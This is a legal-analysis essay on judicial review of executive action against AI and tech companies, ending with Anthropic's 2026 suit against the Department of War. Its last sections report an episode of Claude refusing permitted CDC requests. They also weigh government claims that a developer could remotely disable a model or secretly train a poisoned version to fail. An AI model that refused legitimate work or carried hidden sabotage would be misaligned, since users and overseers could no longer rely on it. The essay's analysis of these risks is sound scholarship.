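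Congress passed a second law in 1798 that let the president expel any foreigner he considered dangerous, even in peacetime. Southwick thought that law would have covered the gang, but it expired in 1800. He accepted the proclamation's findings that the gang was organizing mass illegal migration and using drugs as a weapon, but held that neither amounted to an invasion or an incursion. He gave no weight to the phrase "irregular warfare" because the proclamation used it only as a label, without describing what the gang had done.

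Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, arguing that courts had never second-guessed a president's use of the act in 227 years and that the panel was treating Trump like an ordinary plaintiff who had to prove his case. The history supports him less than it seems to, because every earlier president had used the act in connection with a declared war, and judges had therefore never needed to decide what an invasion was.

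Judge James Ho made the best case for deference when the full court dismissed the appeal. He agreed that the case was moot but would have ruled for the president. A president has a duty to repel invasions, Ho wrote, so he must have the power to decide when one is happening. Everyone agrees that judges cannot question a declaration of war by Congress, and Ho thought it strange to trust Congress when it starts a war but not the president when he defends the country. The act also applies to an invasion that a foreign government has only "threatened", and judges are badly placed to assess threats. Ho also quoted *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Supreme Court said that a president's evidence of danger might fall short of "strict technical proof" and might contain secrets he cannot safely reveal. Wilson, Hydrick and Spate (2025), writing for South Carolina and other states, also argued that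 precedent ruled out any review of the president's determinations.

Ho's comparison with Congress is weaker than his point about evidence. Congress creates a declared war by voting for it, so a judge who confirms the vote has checked everything the statute requires, but a president cannot create an invasion by announcing one. If his announcement were enough, the words "invasion" and "predatory incursion" would not limit him, and Congress would not have needed to pass a separate peacetime law.

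*Mott* is also a less direct precedent than Ho suggests. It concerned a militiaman who refused to serve in the War of 1812, when British troops were on American soil, and Southwick noted that the militia law of the time expressly left more to the president's judgment.

The most useful precedent for an AI company may be *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), which both sides in the Fifth Circuit cited. The governor of Texas had declared that several counties were in a "state of insurrection" because oil producers were pumping more than the state allowed, and he sent in the National Guard to enforce the limits. The Supreme Court said that the governor's decision that he needed military help was "conclusive", and Oldham quoted this as proof that judges must accept even an absurd emergency. But the Court still ruled for the oil producers, upholding an injunction against the governor because no military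 necessity could justify using his emergency powers to limit their production.

Under *Sterling*, a judge can therefore protect the company without contradicting the president about China. She can accept that there is an emergency, then ask whether it justifies taking control of this business. The match is imperfect because a governor's powers come from state law and nobody thought the oil producers were vital to defeating a foreign rival. The cases are still similar in that the plaintiffs owned private businesses, there was no real fighting, and the executive wanted to control what they produced.

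### An AI race under each law

As Biden's 2023 order suggests, a president could easily declare an AI race emergency under IEEPA. A sudden Chinese breakthrough would fit "unusual and extraordinary" much better than a trade deficit does. As in the steel case, the company should probably not challenge the emergency declaration and should argue instead that IEEPA does not let a president run an American company. The law doesn't mention such a power, no president appears to have claimed it, and the economic stakes would be enormous. IEEPA also covers only property in which foreigners have an interest, which may not include much of what the company owns.

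The government would answer that tariffs were a special case, because the president shares responsibility for national defense but not for taxes. Congress wrote IEEPA for threats it couldn't list in advance and chose strong verbs such as "compel". The plurality in *Learning Resources* itself claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". A judge who took that seriously might hesitate to tell the president that a milder measure against China would be enough.

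This is a respectable argument, and three justices have already accepted something like it. But it mostly shows why Congress might have wanted to give a president this power, not that Congress did so, and all six justices in the majority insisted that the power be found in the text. The government could add that Congress can end an emergency it dislikes, but as Roberts pointed out, in practice that would take enough votes to override a veto.

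The Alien Enemies Act is a much worse fit. A Chinese company that trains a very capable model in China has not entered the United States, and it may not be acting for its government. Southwick accepted that war has changed since 1798 and that a country could now use computers "to disrupt or even cripple an enemy", but he said any modern method would still have to be comparable to an invasion or incursion as people understood those words in 1798. A Chinese cyberattack that shut down American power stations might qualify, but research progress alone would fall far short. The theft of model weights by Chinese military hackers would be a harder case, because it resembles the plundering raids of the 18th century except that nobody crosses the border.

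A president could try calling a Chinese lead in AI a "threatened" invasion. On Ho's view, the president would win because no judge could question that claim. Southwick read "threatened" to mean that the act also covers invasions that fail, so what China threatened would still have to be an invasion.

Southwick's rule about facts could be hard to apply to an AI race emergency, because he promised to accept the president's findings "about what events have occurred" and such an emergency depends on what will happen next. If a president proclaimed that China would use its new model to attack within a year, a judge following Southwick would have to decide whether a prediction counts as a finding of fact. The panel saw one prediction, an FBI assessment made with "medium confidence" that Venezuelan officials would use gang members against Maduro's critics in the United States within 6 to 18 months.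 Southwick said that the trial court would have to test it like other evidence. He gave it no special weight because it was not in the proclamation, so a careful president would put his forecast there.

Ho's point about secret evidence is the most persuasive argument for deference under either law. Intelligence about an unreleased Chinese model would probably never amount to proof, and a president who waited for proof might act too late. This gives courts a reason to accept the president's factual claims about China, but not his interpretation of the statutes.

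Even if courts upheld the president's use of the Alien Enemies Act against China, he would gain power over people, not companies. He could detain or remove Chinese citizens aged 14 or older who had not become U.S. citizens. Trump's proclamation spared permanent residents, but the act doesn't. A frontier AI developer could lose some of its researchers this way while keeping its data centers and model weights.

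In WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*, Lee Gelernt, the prisoners' lawyer, welcomed the panel's ruling as a check on the idea that a president can "simply declare an emergency without any oversight by the courts". The later dismissal shows how a president can still avoid that oversight. The government could remove the three men by other means and leave the judges with nothing to decide, so it didn't have to win the argument about invasions.

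The government would find it harder to end an AI developer's lawsuit in the same way. If it took over the company and then returned its offices and data centers before the final ruling, it would claim that the dispute was over, as it did with Montgomery Ward in 1945. But a case becomes moot only when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful remedy. As long as officials might still have a copy of the model weights, the company could ask a judge to order them to delete it.

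## TikTok and the blacklisting of Chinese technology companies

Unlike the tariff and deportation cases, the lawsuits that Chinese-owned companies brought in American courts between 2012 and 2026 dealt directly with the technological rivalry between the United States and China. The two countries were at peace throughout, and in each case the government said that the company's ties to China made it a danger. TikTok, the most famous of the companies, lost, but several others won at least part of their cases, often because the government had made mistakes that an outsider could check.

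### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok is a video app with more than 170 million American users. A California company runs it in the United States, but its parent, ByteDance, develops the recommendation algorithm in China. Chinese law requires ByteDance to help with the government's intelligence work and to give officials access to its data.

Trump first tried to stop TikTok in August 2020, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions before they took effect, because IEEPA does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials. Trump separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued over that order too, but the court paused the case in 2021 so that the Biden administration could negotiate, and the talks failed.

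Congress then passed its own law in April 2024, after votes of 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, and made it illegal from January 19, 2025 to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold the American business in a way that the president judged would end Chinese control.

The government defended the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to secretly change what they saw on the app. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), in an unsigned opinion that relied only on the concern about data collection. The Court thought Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not have to decide whether the fear of manipulation was really an objection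 to what people say on the app.

TikTok did not dispute that it collected the data, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it because China had better ways to spy. The justices answered that they "must accord substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". The government did not have to show that China had ever taken the data, only that its inference was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. The justices also deferred to the government's choice of means. TikTok had proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement, but they held that the government could prefer a forced sale even if one of these would have been adequate.

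A government lawyer in an AI race emergency would quote all of this, because the Court accepted in peacetime a forecast of what China might do with a technology, without an example of China having done it. The company would reply that the forecast came from Congress. But the Court also gave "substantial respect" to the government's "informed judgment" on national security, and it did not say how much a president acting alone would get.

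Another passage in the TikTok opinion would weaken a company's claim that a takeover violated its freedom of speech. The justices noted that TikTok had cited no case in which the Court treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct regulation of expression. They still assumed that the First Amendment applied, and Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that it plainly did.

### Two weeks and a secret file

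TikTok asked the Supreme Court to step in on December 16, 2024. The justices heard argument on January 10 and ruled on January 17, two days before the deadline. They wrote that the short time was a reason to keep the ruling narrow. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, complained that the Court had only "a fortnight" to resolve a major dispute and called his own observations tentative.

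Chief Justice Burger had made much the same complaint about the Pentagon Papers case. The government lost that case but won the TikTok case, probably because it had a statute to rely on this time.

The government had also given the lower court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices said in a footnote that they had decided the case on the public record alone. Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because a party normally gets a chance to show that the evidence against it is untrue. He suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules look for a solution. He also rejected the manipulation argument outright, because what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another could call "editorial discretion."

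Gorsuch still voted to uphold the law. He quoted the 1948 opinion by Justice Jackson that Harlan had used in 1971, this time for its point that judgments about foreign powers need "large elements of prophecy". But he thought years of study had given the government a convincing public case. The justices could therefore decide the case without reading the secret file. If a president made a claim about an unreleased Chinese model, courts might have hardly any public evidence to rely on.

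Later events make the urgency look doubtful. Trump, then president-elect, had asked the Court to delay the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Biden said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went offline and came back almost at once. On January 20 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if he certified progress toward a sale. He kept renewing the delay for a year. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that moved the American business into a joint venture, in which it kept just under 20 percent.

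The justices deferred to a warning that two presidents then declined to act on. The warning may still have been true, since the public would not necessarily know if China had taken the data. But the presidents' inaction is a reason for judges to ask how officials behave when they are not under time pressure.

### Ralls and the wind farms

In the oldest of these cases, Congress had tried hardest to keep judges out. Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of officials who review foreign purchases of American businesses, decided that the deal threatened national security. On September 28, 2012, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. He acted under a section of the Defense Production Act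 under which such orders "shall not be subject to judicial review" (Ropes & Gray, 2014).

Ralls wanted to know the reasons for Obama's order, but the trial judge dismissed its case because it had already had notice and a chance to put its views to the committee. According to Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to*, she thought the balance was "overwhelmingly in favor of the government". The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed her in July 2014, almost 22 months after the order. It reasoned that Congress had barred review of the president's decision but not of the way he reached it. Squire Patton Boggs (2014) calls the decision the first ruling that the government must share at least some of its evidence in these reviews.

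Ralls gained the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence, and no judge would ever decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. Ralls and the government settled in 2015. An American AI developer would be in a stronger position, because the bar on judicial review covers orders about foreign acquisitions. A president who used another part of the Defense Production Act to take over a domestic company could not rely on that bar.

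### Xiaomi and Luokung

In 1998 Congress told the Pentagon to list companies in the United States with ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon did not publish the list until June 2020. That November Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over these companies and banned Americans from investing in them. On January 14, 2021, six days before he left office, the Pentagon added Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, to the list.

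Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to explain their decisions and support them with evidence. The Pentagon's entire justification was a two-page memo with two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The first was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. The second was that a Chinese ministry had named the company's founder an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce.

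In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that courts owe agencies extra deference on national security, but he ruled against the Pentagon on every point he reached. The Pentagon's memo justifying Xiaomi's blacklisting misquoted the statute and never explained how the two facts it cited satisfied it. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military, and the government's lawyers argued that a "common purpose" could be enough. Contreras held that the word "affiliated" required common ownership or effective control. He thought Xiaomi's investment in AI proved nothing, because every phone maker needs AI, and the Pentagon's reasoning would let it blacklist any Chinese company whose technology had a military use.

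Contreras was also "somewhat skeptical" that national security was at stake. The Pentagon had left this power unused for almost twenty years, and its lawyers could not name any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese state. On Xiaomi's side, the company's market value had fallen by about $10 billion, and he treated the loss as irreparable because the company could not sue the government to recover it.

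The government later agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according to JD Supra. In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Contreras granted a second injunction, to a Chinese data company on the same list. Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021) recounts Luokung's claim that the Pentagon had listed it under the wrong name and corrected the name only after Luokung sued. Luokung dropped the case in June, when a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again.

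### DJI, Hesai and WuXi

Congress had meanwhile written a broader law, Section 1260H of the defense act for 2021, which it expanded in 2024. The Pentagon can now list a company for knowingly receiving help from the Chinese government through programs that China's military planners started. Listed companies cannot get contracts from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and other customers tend to avoid them too.

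DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both lost in the trial court in 2025. Each won at least part of its appeal in August 2026, in opinions that Judge Bradley Garcia of the D.C. Circuit wrote four days apart.

The Pentagon's public evidence against DJI was about as slight as its evidence against Xiaomi. A news article said that DJI was one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", which get subsidies and tax breaks, and the Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving them. DJI's lawyers said that it never had. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted the inference, because an agency needs only evidence that a reasonable person might find adequate. The outcome differed from Xiaomi's largely because the statute let Garcia rely on state assistance, whereas Contreras was looking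 for ownership or control by the Chinese military.

But both sides also agreed that the Pentagon had to find that DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and the Pentagon had blacked out everything in that section of its report except the heading. The trial judge had not read the unredacted version and relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. Garcia ruled that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. No one in the courtroom knew whether the redacted reasons had anything to do with the ones the lawyers were defending, so Garcia sent that part of the case back.

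Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, went further. Following *Ralls* and two cases about terrorist designations, he held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before deciding. To skip this step, the government would need a more specific reason than national security in general, as in an older case about a yacht that its owner could have sailed away if warned. The Pentagon said that warned companies might hide their ties to China, but it could not explain why a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion would be likely to do so.

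A president who took over an AI company would have a better excuse for acting before a hearing. Someone with access to the weights could send a copy abroad or delete the originals between the notice and the hearing. A judge who follows *Hesai* might well accept that excuse, and the company would then have to make its case after officials had taken control.

DJI and Hesai both remain on the list, and their cases continue (Todd, 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). Garcia left Hesai's listing in force while the Pentagon fixes its procedure, and the Pentagon had already listed both companies again in June 2026 for new reasons.

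That June update also added WuXi AppTec, a company that does laboratory research for drug makers. The amended law requires the Pentagon to publish its justification, and for WuXi it published one sentence. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing, which he compared to a scarlet letter. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the evidence for the Pentagon's sentence was weak. The Pentagon believed that a Chinese state-owned company held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but that figure was the share of one investment fund's money that was in WuXi stock. The fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of WuXi. The evidence of a link to the Chinese army was that a WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory for a drug study at an army hospital, and the applicant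 for that study was a European company.

Boasberg left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why that evidence meets the statute. So even a company that wins completely on the administrative record may only delay a lasting listing, though the delay could matter a lot to a company in a race.

Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi each had an injunction within about two months of suing. DJI waited 22 months for its appeal ruling and Hesai 27, and both got less. Part of the gap arises because companies with the strongest evidence are more likely to ask for an injunction. An AI developer whose weights were at stake would have to ask for one even if its evidence were weak.

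The Pentagon's June update also named Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models. Alibaba's lawsuit against the Pentagon is the case closest to AI, but it has barely begun. On October 26 a federal judge in California barred the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule on the listing and wanted to see the Pentagon's evidence first.

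### Answering evidence you cannot see

WuXi could catch the mistake about the 5.32 percent figure because the figure came from a web page that WuXi could read. If the figure had been in a classified report, only the judge would have seen it, and he would have had no reason to doubt it. Courts handle this problem in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they let a company dispute.

The simplest option is for the judge to read the classified record without showing it to the company. The 2024 amendment to Section 1260H expressly allows this. The company can still argue about what the statute means and whether the government's public reasons are good enough, and it can suggest questions for the judge to ask. But it cannot point out factual errors in evidence it has not seen, so the judge has to find them without its help.

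Under *Ralls* and *Hesai*, a company also gets to see the unclassified part of the record, which helps a lot if officials relied on annual reports and news articles but very little if the important evidence is intelligence. An unclassified summary gives the company more, because the government has to describe the substance of the secret evidence without revealing its source. *Al Haramain* (2012) concerned an Oregon charity that the Treasury had accused of supporting terrorism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, though it found that the failure hadn't changed the outcome. A summary would be unusually valuable to an AI company. If the government claimed in one that a Chinese laboratory would finish training a certain kind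 of model by spring, the company's researchers could say whether the laboratory had enough chips, even without knowing the source.

A cleared lawyer sees the evidence itself but may not discuss it with the client. This has worked tolerably well for Guantanamo prisoners, whose lawyers could look for contradictions and unreliable witnesses. A lawyer reading a technical assessment of an AI model would need help from an engineer, who would also need a clearance. The executive decides who gets a clearance, and in the hydrogen bomb case it refused to clear three of the physicists who wanted to help the magazine. Garcia let the trial judge decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access to the classified record.

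The state secrets privilege works differently because it removes evidence from the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sued over the crash of a bomber that had been testing secret equipment and sought the accident report. The Court held that the government may withhold evidence if the department's head personally considers the matter and formally claims the privilege, and if the judge is satisfied that there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. It added that judges should not always insist on reading the document first, and no judge in the case read the report. When the report became public decades later, it was mostly about poor maintenance.

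A president defending a takeover would usually want the judge to read the intelligence supporting it. He would have more reason to claim the privilege over assessments by analysts who disagreed. The company might then be unable to show the judge those assessments, even if it knew they existed.

If the state secrets privilege makes a fair decision impossible, a court can end the case without deciding who is right. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors and the Navy disputed the cancellation of a stealth aircraft, and the contractors could not present their main defense without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood on the day the lawsuit began. If a company sued after a seizure, the same outcome would leave the government in control. But the ruling was about contracts, and the company would argue that a court can decide whether a statute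 allows the president to run an AI business without considering any secrets.

### Rivalry, or Congress and the record?

These cases may show either that judges defer whenever the government invokes China or that they defer when Congress has authorized the action and the evidence holds up.

The TikTok cases come close to a controlled test of whether a law from Congress makes courts more deferential. In 2020 Trump acted against the company under a general emergency law, and trial judges stopped him. By 2025 the alleged danger was nearly the same, but Congress had passed a law, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. The comparison is imperfect because the government had also spent those years collecting evidence, and the 2020 orders never reached the Supreme Court. The blacklist cases help to separate the effect of the statute from the effect of the evidence. The evidence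 against Xiaomi and DJI was similarly weak, but only DJI, which was blacklisted under a broader statute, lost on that point. WuXi was blacklisted under the same statute as DJI and won because the evidence against it was wrong.

The second reading therefore fits much better. Still, the rivalry with China did help the government somewhat. No judge in these cases doubted that China posed a security threat in general, and Garcia cited security when he left Hesai on the list after finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's rights.

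These rulings are limited evidence of how courts would act in an AI race. Nearly all of them come from one courthouse in Washington, and companies are more likely to sue when the government's evidence against them is weak. More importantly, the government never told these judges that the country had only months left to act. A judge who is strict about a sloppy memo on smartphones may be less strict if ruling against the government could give China a decisive lead in AI.

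On this reading, a takeover order would start from a weak legal position, because no statute was written for it and most of the record would be secret. A thin record also became an issue when Anthropic sued the Department of War in 2026. But a president who signs the order himself would have an advantage over the Pentagon officials who listed Xiaomi, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president personally. The company could still sue the department that carried out the order and argue that no law authorized it, but it would have a harder time winning just by showing that the president had explained the order poorly.

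Foreign ownership limits how far these cases apply to an American AI developer. Congress has given officials explicit powers over foreign-controlled businesses, and for TikTok and the listed companies the foreign tie was the danger. An American developer has no such tie and should get at least the procedural rights that Ralls and Hesai got. Its nationality would help less in challenging the president's forecast, which would still be about a laboratory in China, where judges feel least able to contradict him. The government also did much less to these companies than a takeover would do. Officials did not run them, DJI could keep selling drones around the world, and ByteDance could sell its American business.

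## Anthropic against the Department of War, 2026

Anthropic is an American company without the Chinese ties that hurt TikTok and Hesai. But in March 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, excluded it from defense work as a danger to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts over largely the same events. A trial judge in San Francisco ruled for the company twice, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government twice.

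This case resembles a dispute over a takeover order more closely than any other. The plaintiff is a frontier AI developer, the judges had to weigh evidence about how AI models work, and American forces were fighting Iran when the appeals court first ruled. But the department was refusing to buy Anthropic's product, which is very different from seizing the company.

### Two limits on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its commercial rules and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without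 a human decision. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, and neither side disputed them in the San Francisco case.

In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and in January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

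The government's best argument is that the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in operations that nobody elected it to have. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, and an officer in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait for an answer. Anthropic's best reply is that it knew better than its customer where the model fails, and that the department could buy a different one. This reply is strong on weapons, where the disagreement was mostly technical, but weaker on surveillance, where Anthropic was partly objecting to what the law allows.

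On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not say its models were unsafe. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

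Lin later treated these threats as contradictory, because a blacklisting labels a company dangerous, while the Defense Production Act is for companies the country needs. The contradiction is real if the danger is sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply the army. It is less clear if the danger is dependence, because a military that relies heavily on a product has more reason to worry that the supplier might withhold it.

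Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using the company's technology. He gave the department and others up to six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate in the meantime. Hegseth then told his department to designate the company and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it, even on non-military work.

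According to an early analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, Claude did raise some concerns about vendor reliability, but Trump and Hegseth had chosen legally weak ways to deal with them.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, using two laws with similar purposes and different wording.

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010 and covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy. Its definition of the risk says "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise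 subvert". It also lets officials shorten the usual procedure, which includes notifying the company, when national security is urgently at stake.

Anthropic had to go to two courts because the two laws have separate routes to judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026). On March 9, it sued in San Francisco over the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The same day, it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the Section 4713 designation (Anthropic, 2026). Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Section 4713 sends companies straight to the appeals court and gives them 60 days to file.

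Most outsiders who filed briefs in Washington supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. So did Alan Rozenshtein, who had predicted in 2025 that courts would defer to presidents in an AI crisis. He could consistently expect deference and argue against it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

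### Interim relief during the Iran war

Lin ruled first, on March 26, and blocked Trump's order, the ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not make the department use Claude, and she left it free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The next day the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, restored Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

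Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend it. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win, deciding instead by comparing the harm each side would suffer. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

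The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they thought the harm was mostly financial. They reasoned that a hearing before the designation would have mattered to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and they saw nothing to suggest that it had stopped expressing its views. They also noted signs that the dispute had been good for business. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude's app was second in the app store. He had also said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers.

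The harm to Anthropic looks much greater in Lin's record. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The difference is partly because Lin was considering a ban covering the whole government and, on its face, every military contractor's private dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit was considering only exclusion from the department's own work.

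The D.C. Circuit wrote that a stay would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict. That was the conflict with Iran, in which the military was using Claude, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict", and thought the balance favored the government.

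It is unclear how much the war influenced the judges. They mentioned it when they introduced the government's interest and again when they decided between the two sides. But most of their other reasons would have applied in peacetime too. Anthropic had ruled out uses that the department considered essential, the department relied on Anthropic for updates, and the two sides had recently disagreed about what the existing policy allowed. Amodei had also accused the department of "straight up lies". The judges cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, which did not involve a war, for the general point that courts do not lightly override national security judgments.

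Henderson's vote is perhaps the best evidence that courts decide interim relief by different rules from the merits. The April order records no dissent. But she called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May 19 hearing (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*), and in September she voted to rule against it. She may have made up her mind only after April. Still, a judge who strongly doubts that the government is acting lawfully can be unwilling to interfere with military supplies during fighting.

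Anthropic had a good answer to the fear of interference. The department had itself ordered the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Even without the designation, the department could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, so a stay would not necessarily have forced it to keep a supplier it distrusted. The government's best reply is that ordinary procurement decisions would not fully solve the problem of contractors who had built Claude into products they sold to the department. Lin later rejected this argument because the regulations on excluded suppliers seemed to cover subcontractors too, and because Michael had not mentioned the problem in his original memorandum.

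A company fighting a takeover would have one advantage over Anthropic, since the loss of its model weights would be hard to describe as "relatively contained". But the company might have more trouble with the financial part of its claim, since it could usually seek compensation for property the government took.

### Three ways a model could fail the military

The D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The government had raised three dangers, and proving each one takes different evidence.

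One of the government's concerns was a remote shutdown. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's red lines. On March 17 he told Lin in a sworn statement that something like this was "reasonably likely". Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, because a deployed model does not change on its own and the company cannot access it, alter it, turn it off or read what the department types into it. In a second statement, on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and the government later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

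The government's most alarming technical claim stood in open court for about a week before Anthropic corrected it. Lin thought the department could have avoided the mistake by showing Anthropic its reasoning first. Like WuXi, Anthropic could correct the mistake only because it could read the evidence, which the government had filed publicly.

The government next argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by secretly training it to fail. The best argument for this theory is that nobody can fully inspect what a large model will do, so a hidden flaw might get through testing. Anthropic replied that the department and outside cloud companies test each version before the military uses it, and that the department decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black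 box" AI model.

That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors. Michael distrusted the company mainly because it had insisted on its terms and made statements to the press, and because one of its executives had asked about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no action over the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin could not see how any of this suggested sabotage.

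The third danger, which does not require anyone to act in secret, is that a model trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse ones its developer would have allowed. This had happened in 2025, when Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, not the one for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the episode shows that the danger was real, and an unexpected refusal in combat would be more serious because it could kill people.

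Katsas and Rao seemed more concerned by this unpredictability at the May hearing. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

When nobody fully understands how a model works, the side that has to prove something tends to be at a disadvantage. Lin wanted the government to give a concrete reason for expecting Anthropic to misbehave, so being unable to see inside the model did not help the government. Katsas and Rao asked whether the secretary could reasonably worry, and the same lack of understanding gave them a reason to defer to him.

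### Lin's final ruling

By the end of July both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case from the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for Lawfare. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims.

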